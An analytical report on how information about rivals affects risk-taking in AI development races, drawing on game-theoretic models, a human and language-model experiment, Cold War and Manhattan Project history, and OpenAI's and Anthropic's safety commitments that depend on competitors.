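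## How knowledge of rivals changes risk-taking in models and experiments

A developer that can't tell whether it is ahead still has to decide how much speed to give up for safety. Researchers using mathematical models have reached conflicting answers about whether better information about rivals would help. It could, because a developer that knew it was far ahead could slow down without losing its lead. Part of the conflict comes from confusing information about how capable a rival is with information about whether it has stopped developing. A developer can have one without the other. Published test scores, for example, give some indication of a rival's capability, but they don't show whether a rival that announced a pause has really paused.

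### A race in which the highest score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which measures how fast it could go with no precautions. Capabilities are independent random numbers, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no risk). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

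A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) that a team with an enmity of 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1, it regards the two as equally bad.

If every team can see every capability, only the top two matter. Suppose the leader's capability is higher by Δ and it chooses safety s. To beat it, the runner-up would need a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can raise its safety until these are equal:

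s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ ÷ e

If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.6, which leaves a 40% risk of disaster. The runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to win, and losing is also worth 0.3 (half of 0.6), so it gains nothing by trying. If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.5, and would prefer that to the 0.4 it gets from losing.

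This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also worked out the equilibrium for teams with less information. If teams don't know even their own capability, they all choose the same safety level. Cutting it by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. Gain and loss balance at:

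s = μ ÷ (en)

If each team knows its own capability but nobody else's, it chooses:

s = c ÷ (en − e + 1)

Both formulas have a maximum of 1. In the second, weaker teams take more risk. The table gives the overall chance of disaster for two teams.

| Enmity | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
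| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Public information is usually the most dangerous when capabilities vary widely, because its danger comes from a close race at the top, where a team with a small lead takes few precautions. If teams know only their own capability, the danger comes from weak teams, and a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. Doubling μ roughly halves the chance that two teams are close together, but it cuts the chance that both are weak to a quarter.

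In the third row, making capabilities public lowers the risk, so even in this model more information isn't always worse. The column for complete ignorance matters little for developers today. Armstrong and colleagues defended it in 2013 by arguing that teams knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now test their own models, so the realistic choice is between the last two columns.

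A given lead produces more safety when losing matters less. Bova, Müller and Harack add a windfall clause, in which all teams promise to donate a share of any enormous profits. Suppose the share is half, and the teams regard the donated money as 40% as bad as a disaster. The clause then multiplies enmity by (1 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.4), or 0.625. In the earlier example, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31 and the leader's safety rises from 0.6 to 0.96, even though no team learns anything new.

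### When luck helps decide the winner

In that model, the tiniest advantage in score guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, dropped this assumption. They consider two states, and the one with the lower score still has a chance:

chance that state A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × (A's score − B's score)))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. If A's score is 0.1 higher, its chance of winning is 52% when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. The race to build an atomic bomb became more decisive in this sense as physicists learned more. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much closer to a bomb an extra year of work would bring them. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the United States to forecast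 how long the work would take.

Luck makes cutting corners less worthwhile. Take two states that know they are exactly level. If one of them cuts its safety by ε, its chance of winning rises by εm/4, and winning is worth es more than losing. The extra risk costs it ε/2, because it wins half the time. These balance at:

s = 2 ÷ (em), up to a maximum of 1

At an enmity of 0.5, evenly matched rivals choose full safety if m is 4, a safety level of 0.4 if m is 10, and 0.04 if m is 100. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race, where m is effectively infinite, they choose a safety level of 0.

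Disclosure therefore has two opposing effects. Rivals may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and sacrifice safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find that the second effect outweighs the first only in highly decisive races. In the case they plot, public information is the riskiest condition when m is above 6, and private information is the riskiest below that.

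This happens because states respond to luck at different speeds. As decisiveness falls, two states that know they are close see that cutting corners helps them less, so both quickly become more careful. A state that knows only its own capability expects a wider gap, so a little more luck barely changes its odds and it raises its safety more slowly. Weak states, which take the most risk, also win more often as luck matters more. As in the earlier model, states that know nothing about capabilities are never more dangerous than states that know only their own.

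Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also ask what happens if the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. Each state then bears the full loss of speed from its precautions but controls only part of the risk, so it takes fewer precautions. If the two states contribute equally to the risk, enmity is 1 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, safety can fall by half.

Their historical cases show both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with its own 40. Secrecy had led the United States to rush because it thought it was behind when it was ahead. Public information started the satellite race. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the Americans that they were close behind, so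 they sped up and launched their own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, assembled a nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990, and no rival raced to match it.

These examples are suggestive, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model, and building more missiles isn't the same as building each one less carefully. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager tentatively conclude that publishing capabilities seems beneficial, at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology. They point out that leading AI companies were regularly publishing results and still investing in safety, which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model would not predict. This evidence is weaker now that companies have become more secretive. The three researchers also warn against relying too much on any single model, including their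 own.

### Whether an unseen lead makes a developer more careful

One objection to secrecy is that it must make leaders reckless. When capabilities are public, a leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. According to the objection, a leader that can't see its rivals' capabilities would have to assume its lead was zero, so even a real lead would not make it more cautious.

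This doesn't follow in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Suppose an invented developer, Oak, has one rival and a capability of 0.9, where capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5.

| Rival's capability | Oak's true lead | Oak's safety if both capabilities are public | Oak's safety if it knows only its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

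The objection is partly right, because Oak's behaviour doesn't depend on a lead it can't see. But Oak still knows that it is strong and that most of its possible rivals are weaker, so it has no reason to assume its rival is level with it. Compared with full disclosure, secrecy makes Oak much more careful when its rival is close behind and less careful when its rival is far behind.

The answer changes if developers know they are bunched together. Suppose everyone knows that all capabilities lie between 0.8 and 1. Oak's safety then depends on how far its capability is above the bottom of that range, and falls from 0.6 to (0.9 − 0.8) ÷ 1.5, or about 0.07. Correlated progress has a similar effect. If the discoveries that made Oak strong have probably reached its rival too, Oak can infer little about its lead from a high score. Leading American developers are often only a few months apart and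 learn from the same published work, so the objection is stronger for them than it appears from the table.

Even so, developers that believe they are level with their rivals give up most of their caution only if the race is decisive. With an enmity of 0.5 and a decisiveness of 4, level rivals still choose full safety. The objection therefore holds when developers expect the race to be close and a slight advantage to decide it.

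Secrecy undermines restraint more when the restraint depends on measuring a lead. A developer willing to slow down only while it is three months ahead can't follow that rule without knowing how advanced its rivals are. Company policies that tie a pause to a lead have the same weakness.

### Waiting for a rival to stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why firms that would all prefer to stop might keep going.

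In one model, two firms advance their technology at the same constant speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, there is some risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. The risk depends only on the more advanced firm and disappears once both have stopped. The firms start with equal technology, so each needs to know only whether the other is still developing.

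Fudenberg and Koh model a firm that compares how fast further progress would raise its profits with how fast disaster might arrive. At some point, the danger outweighs the gain even if its rival stands still. They prove that firms that see each other's decisions immediately never go beyond this point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice at once and have no reason to continue. Competition can still lead the firms to go well past the point that would be best for them jointly.

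The proof no longer works if a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. Until the rival notices, the firm that stopped is losing customers and is still exposed to disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example is easier to follow with one unit of time read as a year. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 25%, and it discounts future profits at 10%. Disaster arrives at a rate of one a year, which means a 63% chance within any year of continued development. Each outcome has a value in years of current profit:

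- if both firms stop now, each gets 10;
- if both race until disaster, each gets about 1.18;
- if one stops and the other never does, the one that stopped gets about 0.74.

In this example, a firm loses 0.44 by stopping alone rather than racing, but gains 8.8 if both firms stop. Stopping first is therefore worthwhile even if the rival is slow to learn of it. If each firm is sure that the other is rational, racing can continue forever only if a stop would go unnoticed for more than 15 years on average.

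With faster news the firms always stop eventually, but each would like the other to go first, so they may overshoot. Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper limit on the average overshoot. For an average delay of d years, their example gives:

average overshoot ≤ d + 13.6d ÷ (1 − 18.3d)

With a delay of one day, the average overshoot is at most about 15 days, and with a delay of ten days it is at most about nine months. At 20 days or more, the formula gives no limit. The true overshoot may be much smaller, since the formula covers the worst equilibrium. A shorter delay reduces the overshoot because a firm that holds out earns extra profit only until its rival notices, while the danger harms both firms for as long as they continue.

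### When firms doubt each other

A firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop, whatever it saw, perhaps because the rival's leaders think the danger is imaginary. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival a "crazy type" and find three zones of trust. The boundaries below come from the same example with an average delay of two years.

| Chance that the rival is rational | What can happen |
|---|---|
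| Below 9% | Both firms always race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop together at once, or may race forever |
| Above 17% | Two rational firms may still race forever, but the chance of this has an upper limit |

The upper limit on the probability that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as each firm becomes more confident that the other is rational. If each thinks there is an even chance that the other is rational, the limit is 4%. The limits are so low because disaster is so likely in this example. If the danger were smaller, firms would need more confidence in each other before they stopped racing.

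Faster monitoring can make matters worse at first. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8.3% chance (odds of 9 to 100) that its rival is rational.

| Average time before a firm notices that its rival has stopped | What can happen |
|---|---|
| 3 years | Rational firms may stop together at once, or may race forever |
| 1 year | Both firms always race until disaster |
| 6 months | Two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 90% |
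| 1 month | Two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 38% |

Two firms can stop together or one after the other, and monitoring affects these options differently. If both are due to stop on the same day, each is tempted to carry on until it has confirmed that the other stopped. If confirmation takes three years, carrying on is too dangerous, because disaster would probably come first. If it takes one year, the temptation is strong enough to ruin the plan. Alternatively, one firm can stop first and hope that its rival follows, which is worthwhile only if the rival will notice soon. In this example, monitoring has to bring the delay below about seven months before stopping first becomes attractive, and the guarantee is weak even then.

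These results depend heavily on stops being permanent, but OpenAI's pause in September 2026 lasted 11 days. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms can resume development, the threat of a rival restarting could prolong a race or help enforce an early stop. They also consider a danger that persists after development ends. In that case, stopping only prevents the risk from rising further, so firms have no safety reason to stop if the risk is high but no longer rising.

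### Progress that rivals see only after release

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let the firms change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the fastest possible pace of development, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the most advanced model is ahead of safety research. The firms can race or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

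If both firms start level with safety research, they do better by pacing together than by racing together when:

effective yearly risk from racing ≥ (1 − g) × yearly profit growth when both advance at full speed

For example, if g is one half and profits would grow by 6% a year, pacing is better for both firms once the effective risk reaches 3% a year. Each firm might still gain if it alone stopped pacing. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable at low risk and only pacing is stable at high risk. In between, either can be stable, so the result depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

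They then suppose that a firm's new capability stays hidden until it deploys the model. This makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can secretly speed up and build a lead before its rival can respond. With a six-month delay and safety research advancing at half speed, a firm that broke away would be three months of full-speed progress ahead by the time its first faster model came out. Their analysis may understate the temptation to break away, because in it a firm gains nothing from a hidden capability until deployment. But METR found that Anthropic's internal models were already speeding up the company's research.

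Sharing methods has a different effect from revealing scores or speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models several labs that compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of catastrophe. In an illustrative calculation, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, while a common limit on the share of their effort spent on research would stretch it to 69 months. If every lab published its findings immediately, they would slow to that coordinated pace, because none could get ahead. If only one lab restrained itself, the others would gain as much from speeding up as before, so the race would not slow.

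### Warnings that rivals don't believe

A developer may also have evidence of danger that its rivals lack. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, considers two labs that each have a private system for detecting risk. Each decides whether to share its evidence and whether to start a costly safety project. A lab that receives a warning may suspect the sender of exaggerating to slow it down. Because each lab fears losing its position, the labs can also get stuck with thresholds for action so high that even compelling evidence doesn't lead to a coordinated response.

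Selective disclosure makes warnings less credible. Suppose a lab runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Even if the model is harmless, the chance that at least one test raises an alarm is 40%. A rival that sees only the alarming result, and knows that the lab chose what to share, has little reason to act on it. In the ICML model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. A lab far ahead of everyone else may therefore be the first to see a danger but have the most trouble convincing others of it.

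*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic, because in its model even a real but limited disaster would not slow the race by itself. Everyone might accept that the technology was more dangerous than they had thought, but the first to deploy it would still take nearly the whole prize. The disaster would slow the race only if it led to new rules that changed the rewards, such as liability for harm or a windfall clause.

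### Which assumptions divide the models

The main disagreement about publishing capabilities is over whether a small lead settles the race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's warning about information applies best if it does, while Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's case for openness applies if it doesn't. Recent experience suggests that it doesn't, since leads at the frontier have usually lasted only a few months, but recursive self-improvement could make a small lead far more decisive. Nobody can measure how decisive a lead in AI would be, and developers act on what they believe. A company that thinks the winner will take everything will cut corners against a close rival even if it is mistaken.

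In a model where teams' capabilities differ widely, a strong team that can't see its rivals has good reason to feel safe, but developers with similar capabilities lack that reassurance.

Fudenberg and Koh's support for transparency need not contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, because their models concern different facts. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, teams choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other. If they learn that a rival is close, they learn only how hard they have to compete. Fudenberg and Koh's firms respond over time, so seeing one firm stop can persuade the other to stop. One could therefore consistently want developers to reveal quickly whether they have paused but keep their exact scores private.

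In practice, a single disclosure can contain several kinds of information. Evidence that a company has stopped training may also reveal how much computing power it has, and a published method both shows rivals where the leader is and helps them catch up. If the models are a good guide, ways of verifying a pause would have to separate these kinds of information.

### How people behave when they fall behind

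All these models assume that developers calculate their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people play. Paired participants chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

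Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) later gave the same game to language models, and their paper, *Humans Are More Diverse*, lists the payoffs. In each round, a Safe player earns 1 point if the opponent also plays Safe and 0.6 if not. An Unsafe player earns 2.4 against Safe and 2 against Unsafe. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and players who tie share them. But a winner, unlike a loser, may suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

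A single Unsafe choice can be tempting even at the highest risk. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, for a total of 110.4 points. The choice carries a 10% chance of losing everything, so the expected payoff is about 99 points. If both players choose Unsafe in every round, they expect only about 7 points each.

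The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's main preregistered predictions. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and their separately measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The results that gave the paper its title come from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs.

The clearest pattern was that participants responded to their opponent's last move. If the opponent had just played Unsafe, the odds that a participant would also play Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). For a participant who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that raises the probability to 65%.

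The evidence about falling behind is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead multiplied a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 0.74 (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), so being one step behind would raise a 50% probability of choosing Unsafe to 57%. The effect was no longer statistically significant when Fernández Domingos and Han excluded participants' first choices (p = 0.113). It also seems to depend on the participant's previous choice. After the participant had played Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the coefficients add up to +0.170 (−0.296 + 0.466), so a larger lead went with slightly more risk-taking.

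Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment supports the idea that people match a rival's recklessness, which is close to how the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model behave. It can't show whether secrecy makes developers safer, because it varied only the maximum risk, not what the players knew about each other. A setback in the game also ruins only the winner, whereas the disasters in the models hurt everyone.

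Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues ran the game with seven language-model endpoints (models as served by a provider) in races of two to five players. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often overall could respond differently to risk, to their opponents and to being ahead or behind. In tests of whether they understood the game, some models recalled the rules well but made mistakes tracking the state of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Changing how the models had to label their answers could also change their choices. These problems make language models poor stand-ins for executives in a study of this kind.

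## Decisions and promises that rest on a belief about who is ahead

In two dangerous weapons races of the twentieth century, the United States greatly overestimated its rival's progress. AI developers are also unsure how advanced their rivals are, and some have made safety promises that depend on how they compare.

### The German atomic bomb

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilárd had written most of it. Their fear was reasonable, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission eight months earlier and Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941. Many of its scientists, especially refugees from Europe, joined to get the bomb before Hitler did.

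Germany had a nuclear research programme, but in June 1942 its leaders decided against trying to build a bomb. According to the essay *Are you really in a race?*, they expected the work to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The Americans didn't achieve their first chain reaction until that December, so for most of the Manhattan Project they were racing a country that had already decided not to try to build a bomb.

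The clearest evidence came from the Alsos mission, a group of American soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies through Europe. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read papers left behind by the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. The papers showed that German work was still at the stage of early reactor experiments. In April 1945, in a cave at Haigerloch, the mission found an experimental reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction.

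Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its bomb project, and he seems to have been the only scientist who left for that reason. The project continued after Germany's defeat. In July 1945 Szilárd and dozens of colleagues petitioned for the United States to use the bomb only if Japan had first refused to surrender. The United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August. By then the war in the Pacific had given the project a second purpose.

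The essay argues that the scientists' fear of Germany brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. That figure is a guess about what an American government would have paid for in peacetime. The dates are firmer evidence. The Allies still believed Germany was in the race more than two years after it had dropped out, and the bomb was nearly finished when they learned the truth.

### The missile gap

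The Soviet Union tested its first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In November the Gaither Report, written by a panel advising President Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap". By the summer of 1958, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred of these missiles by 1961, and thousands later in the 1960s.

These forecasts depended heavily on what Soviet factories could produce in an all-out effort. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged them by boasting that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages". American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower stopped the flights after the Soviets shot down a plane in May 1960.

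In August 1960, the United States recovered the first film from its Corona spy satellites. That mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the earlier spy-plane flights combined. Analysts could then check likely missile sites, such as those along railway lines, since the early Soviet missiles were too big to move by road. By September 1961, officials had lowered their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably lower. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND research institute, later put it at four, all at one site.

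By then the United States had about 40 long-range missiles in service and was building many more. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and he expanded missile production soon after taking office. The expansion continued despite the satellite evidence, and by 1967 the country had more than 1,000 land-based intercontinental missiles.

Correcting the mistake may also have been dangerous. In October 1961, the deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, let the Soviets know in a speech that the United States had seen through their bluff. *Are you really in a race?* argues that the speech humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later. It also describes the Soviet test of the largest bomb ever exploded, nine days after the speech, as part of the immediate response. This is doubtful, because Khrushchev had announced the test before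 Gilpatric spoke.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

In both cases Americans treated what a rival could do as evidence of what it was doing. Germany had the scientists for a bomb project, and the Soviet Union had the factories for hundreds of missiles. An AI developer risks the same error if it infers a rival's progress from the number of chips the rival has.

These cases were chosen for the essay as examples of mistakes, so they don't show how often such beliefs are wrong. The essay acknowledges that people also make the opposite mistake of underestimating a rival. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it took four years.

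The comparison is weakest on the remedy. Satellites could settle the missile question because missiles are large objects that analysts can count, but an image of a data centre doesn't show how good the models inside it are. An AI developer is also unlikely to make a discovery like Goudsmit's, because its main rivals keep releasing models and are clearly still competing. It is more likely to learn that a rival is four months further behind than expected, and that finding could be out of date within weeks.

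AI companies would also have reasons to keep developing models without a rival. They earn money from their models, whereas the Manhattan Project had nothing to sell. A developer that learned it was far ahead might slow down a little, but its investors would still expect new products.

### OpenAI's promise to help a competitor

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI says it is worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for safety. It therefore promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" "comes close to building AGI before we do", it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it suggests that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable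 work.

To apply the promise, OpenAI would have to judge a competitor's values and forecast when each of them will reach AGI. The Charter gives no test for either. Suppose OpenAI thinks a careful rival has a 55% chance of building AGI within two years and that its own chance is 60%. The rival meets the suggested trigger, but OpenAI can say it expects to get there first. The promise takes effect only if OpenAI concludes that it is behind. That conclusion is less likely because a developer tends to get better results from its own models than from anyone else's.

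OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists this clause, along with a cap on investors' returns, among the features meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The promise's status has since become less clear. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, sets out the ideas that guide OpenAI's work without mentioning the promise. He writes that OpenAI expects to work at times with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That may be right in practice, but *Our principles* doesn't withdraw the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June and still contained the promise.

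### Anthropic's promise to delay if it is ahead

Anthropic's promise applies in the opposite situation. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires the company to delay development and deployment if it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The delay lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe or, if sooner, until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

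A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. It crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if the pace of progress in AI capabilities doubles, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and algorithms normally improve effective compute 9-fold in a year, doubling the pace would bring two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement.

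METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before is close to this threshold. The estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, partly because the policy uses a stricter comparison. To cross it, Anthropic must progress at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to its research, and METR warned that its own baseline might have been unusually slow. Anthropic admits in the policy's changelog that the threshold has been difficult to define in practice.

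The condition about competitors is even harder to meet. The policy doesn't define "clear evidence", "soon" or "significant lead". Suppose "soon" means within 6 months. In the worked estimate, Company A's internal model was 4 months ahead of its closest rival's released model. At its usual pace, the rival would match Company A's model within 4 months, so the condition would fail even if the rival had no better unreleased model.

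If "clear evidence" means 95% confidence, A also has to allow for models its rivals haven't released. If rivals' unreleased models are on average 3 months ahead of their released ones, 95% of those leads are shorter than about 9 months (3 × ln 20). A would therefore need to be 15 months ahead of a rival's best released model (6 + 9), and even further ahead to be equally sure about several rivals at once. Leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, so on this reading the promise would rarely apply.

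Anthropic concedes that it will often know too little to tell whether the promise applies, and would then use its best judgement. The policy also requires less evidence to end a delay than to begin one. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence of its lead, but it can end the delay as soon as it stops believing that the lead is significant.

A second promise covers competitors that take strong precautions. The table shows what Anthropic has promised once it has a highly capable model.

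| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it has promised |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | To delay until it can show that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
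| At least one close competitor is careless | No promise to delay |
| Too little to tell | No promise to delay, only to use its best judgement |

The third row includes the most dangerous race, a close one against a careless competitor. Anthropic put it there deliberately. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to keep its own models safe whatever others did. In the new one, it argues that if a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

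Anthropic introduced the clause about its lead in version 3.0, in February 2026, and has kept the wording since. In April it added that it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have taken the old policy as a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. The company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

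GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the old rules also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company into very costly precautions or even a pause. The new clause creates a similar incentive to find that a competitor is close behind. Anthropic might then describe its lead as large to investors and as small when applying its own policy.

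If Anthropic thinks the industry is creating a high level of risk, and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that its competitors pose risks anyway, it must state in its risk report what it knows about how their models and precautions compare with its own. This makes its judgement about competitors easier to examine, though Anthropic may redact the comparison from the public version. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission, must approve the report.

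Other developers have also tied their rules to what competitors do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's condition is easier to check than Anthropic's, because a release is public. Both clauses allow a developer to do less because of its rivals, and neither requires it to slow down if it is ahead.

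OpenAI's Charter promise and Anthropic's lead clause could work well together if everyone knew who was ahead. If Anthropic were clearly first, it would have to slow down until it could show that its models were safe, and OpenAI might have to stop competing and help it. If neither company can tell who is ahead, both can keep developing AI without breaking their commitments.

### Whether a leader can afford to slow down

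Anthropic's clause relies on a common argument, which is that the company in front can give up some speed for safety without losing its place. The argument has four premises:

1. The company is ahead of every rival.
2. It knows that it is ahead.
3. Its lead will last long enough to be useful.
4. Slowing down won't hand the lead to someone else.

A company can be ahead in one respect and behind in another. Alder, in the first invented case, had the best product but a weaker internal model than Birch. If Alder had slowed down because it topped the public rankings, it would have fallen further behind in internal models, which mattered more. Supporters of the argument can reply that a company needs to lead only in whatever makes the race dangerous, such as progress towards AI that improves itself. This more precise premise is no easier to establish, because the abilities that matter for AI research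 are among the hardest to measure.

Uncertainty makes a pause much more expensive. With the errors assumed in the worked estimate, a developer needed a measured lead of about 7 months over one American rival to be 95% sure of being ahead. To be equally sure of still being ahead after a pause, it needs:

measured lead = 7 + 2 × length of the pause (in months)

Each additional month of pause requires two more months of measured lead, because the developer should expect its true lead to be half the lead it measured. A three-month pause would require a measured lead of 13 months.

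One reply is that 95% confidence is too strict a standard. If a company pauses by mistake and a rival passes it, the harm depends on how careful the rival is. thezvi notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Dario Amodei admits Anthropic could still encourage better practices across the industry from second place. If so, the company loses less by slowing down than it might fear, and has a weaker case for racing to stay ahead.

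Even a real lead may disappear quickly. In the worked estimate, a rival two months behind and improving 1.9 times as fast would catch up in about ten weeks, or in just over one month if the leader stopped (2 ÷ 1.9). But the lead only has to last as long as the slowdown, and a company that sees a rival catching up can speed up again. A lead may also last longer if it comes from having more computing power, as Anthropic argues. This advantage may help the United States against China, but American companies with similar amounts of computing power can't rely on it against each other.

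The objection to the last premise, which Anthropic makes in its policy, is that less careful developers could take over while the leader waits, and the leader would lose money and the chance to study the most capable models. Anthropic says that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, so it matters who would take over. But followers learn from the leader's releases and may slow down if the leader does. The objection is also weakest for a company that really is well ahead, because its rivals have the most ground to make up. Every company can make the same objection about the others, which gives all of them a reason to continue even if all would prefer to stop.

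For a single American company, then, the argument usually fails on knowledge. It is more promising for American companies as a group. If they accepted Amodei's estimate that they are generally 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, and started from the middle of that range, the condition for a pause would become:

measured lead = 2 × length of the pause − 2 (in months)

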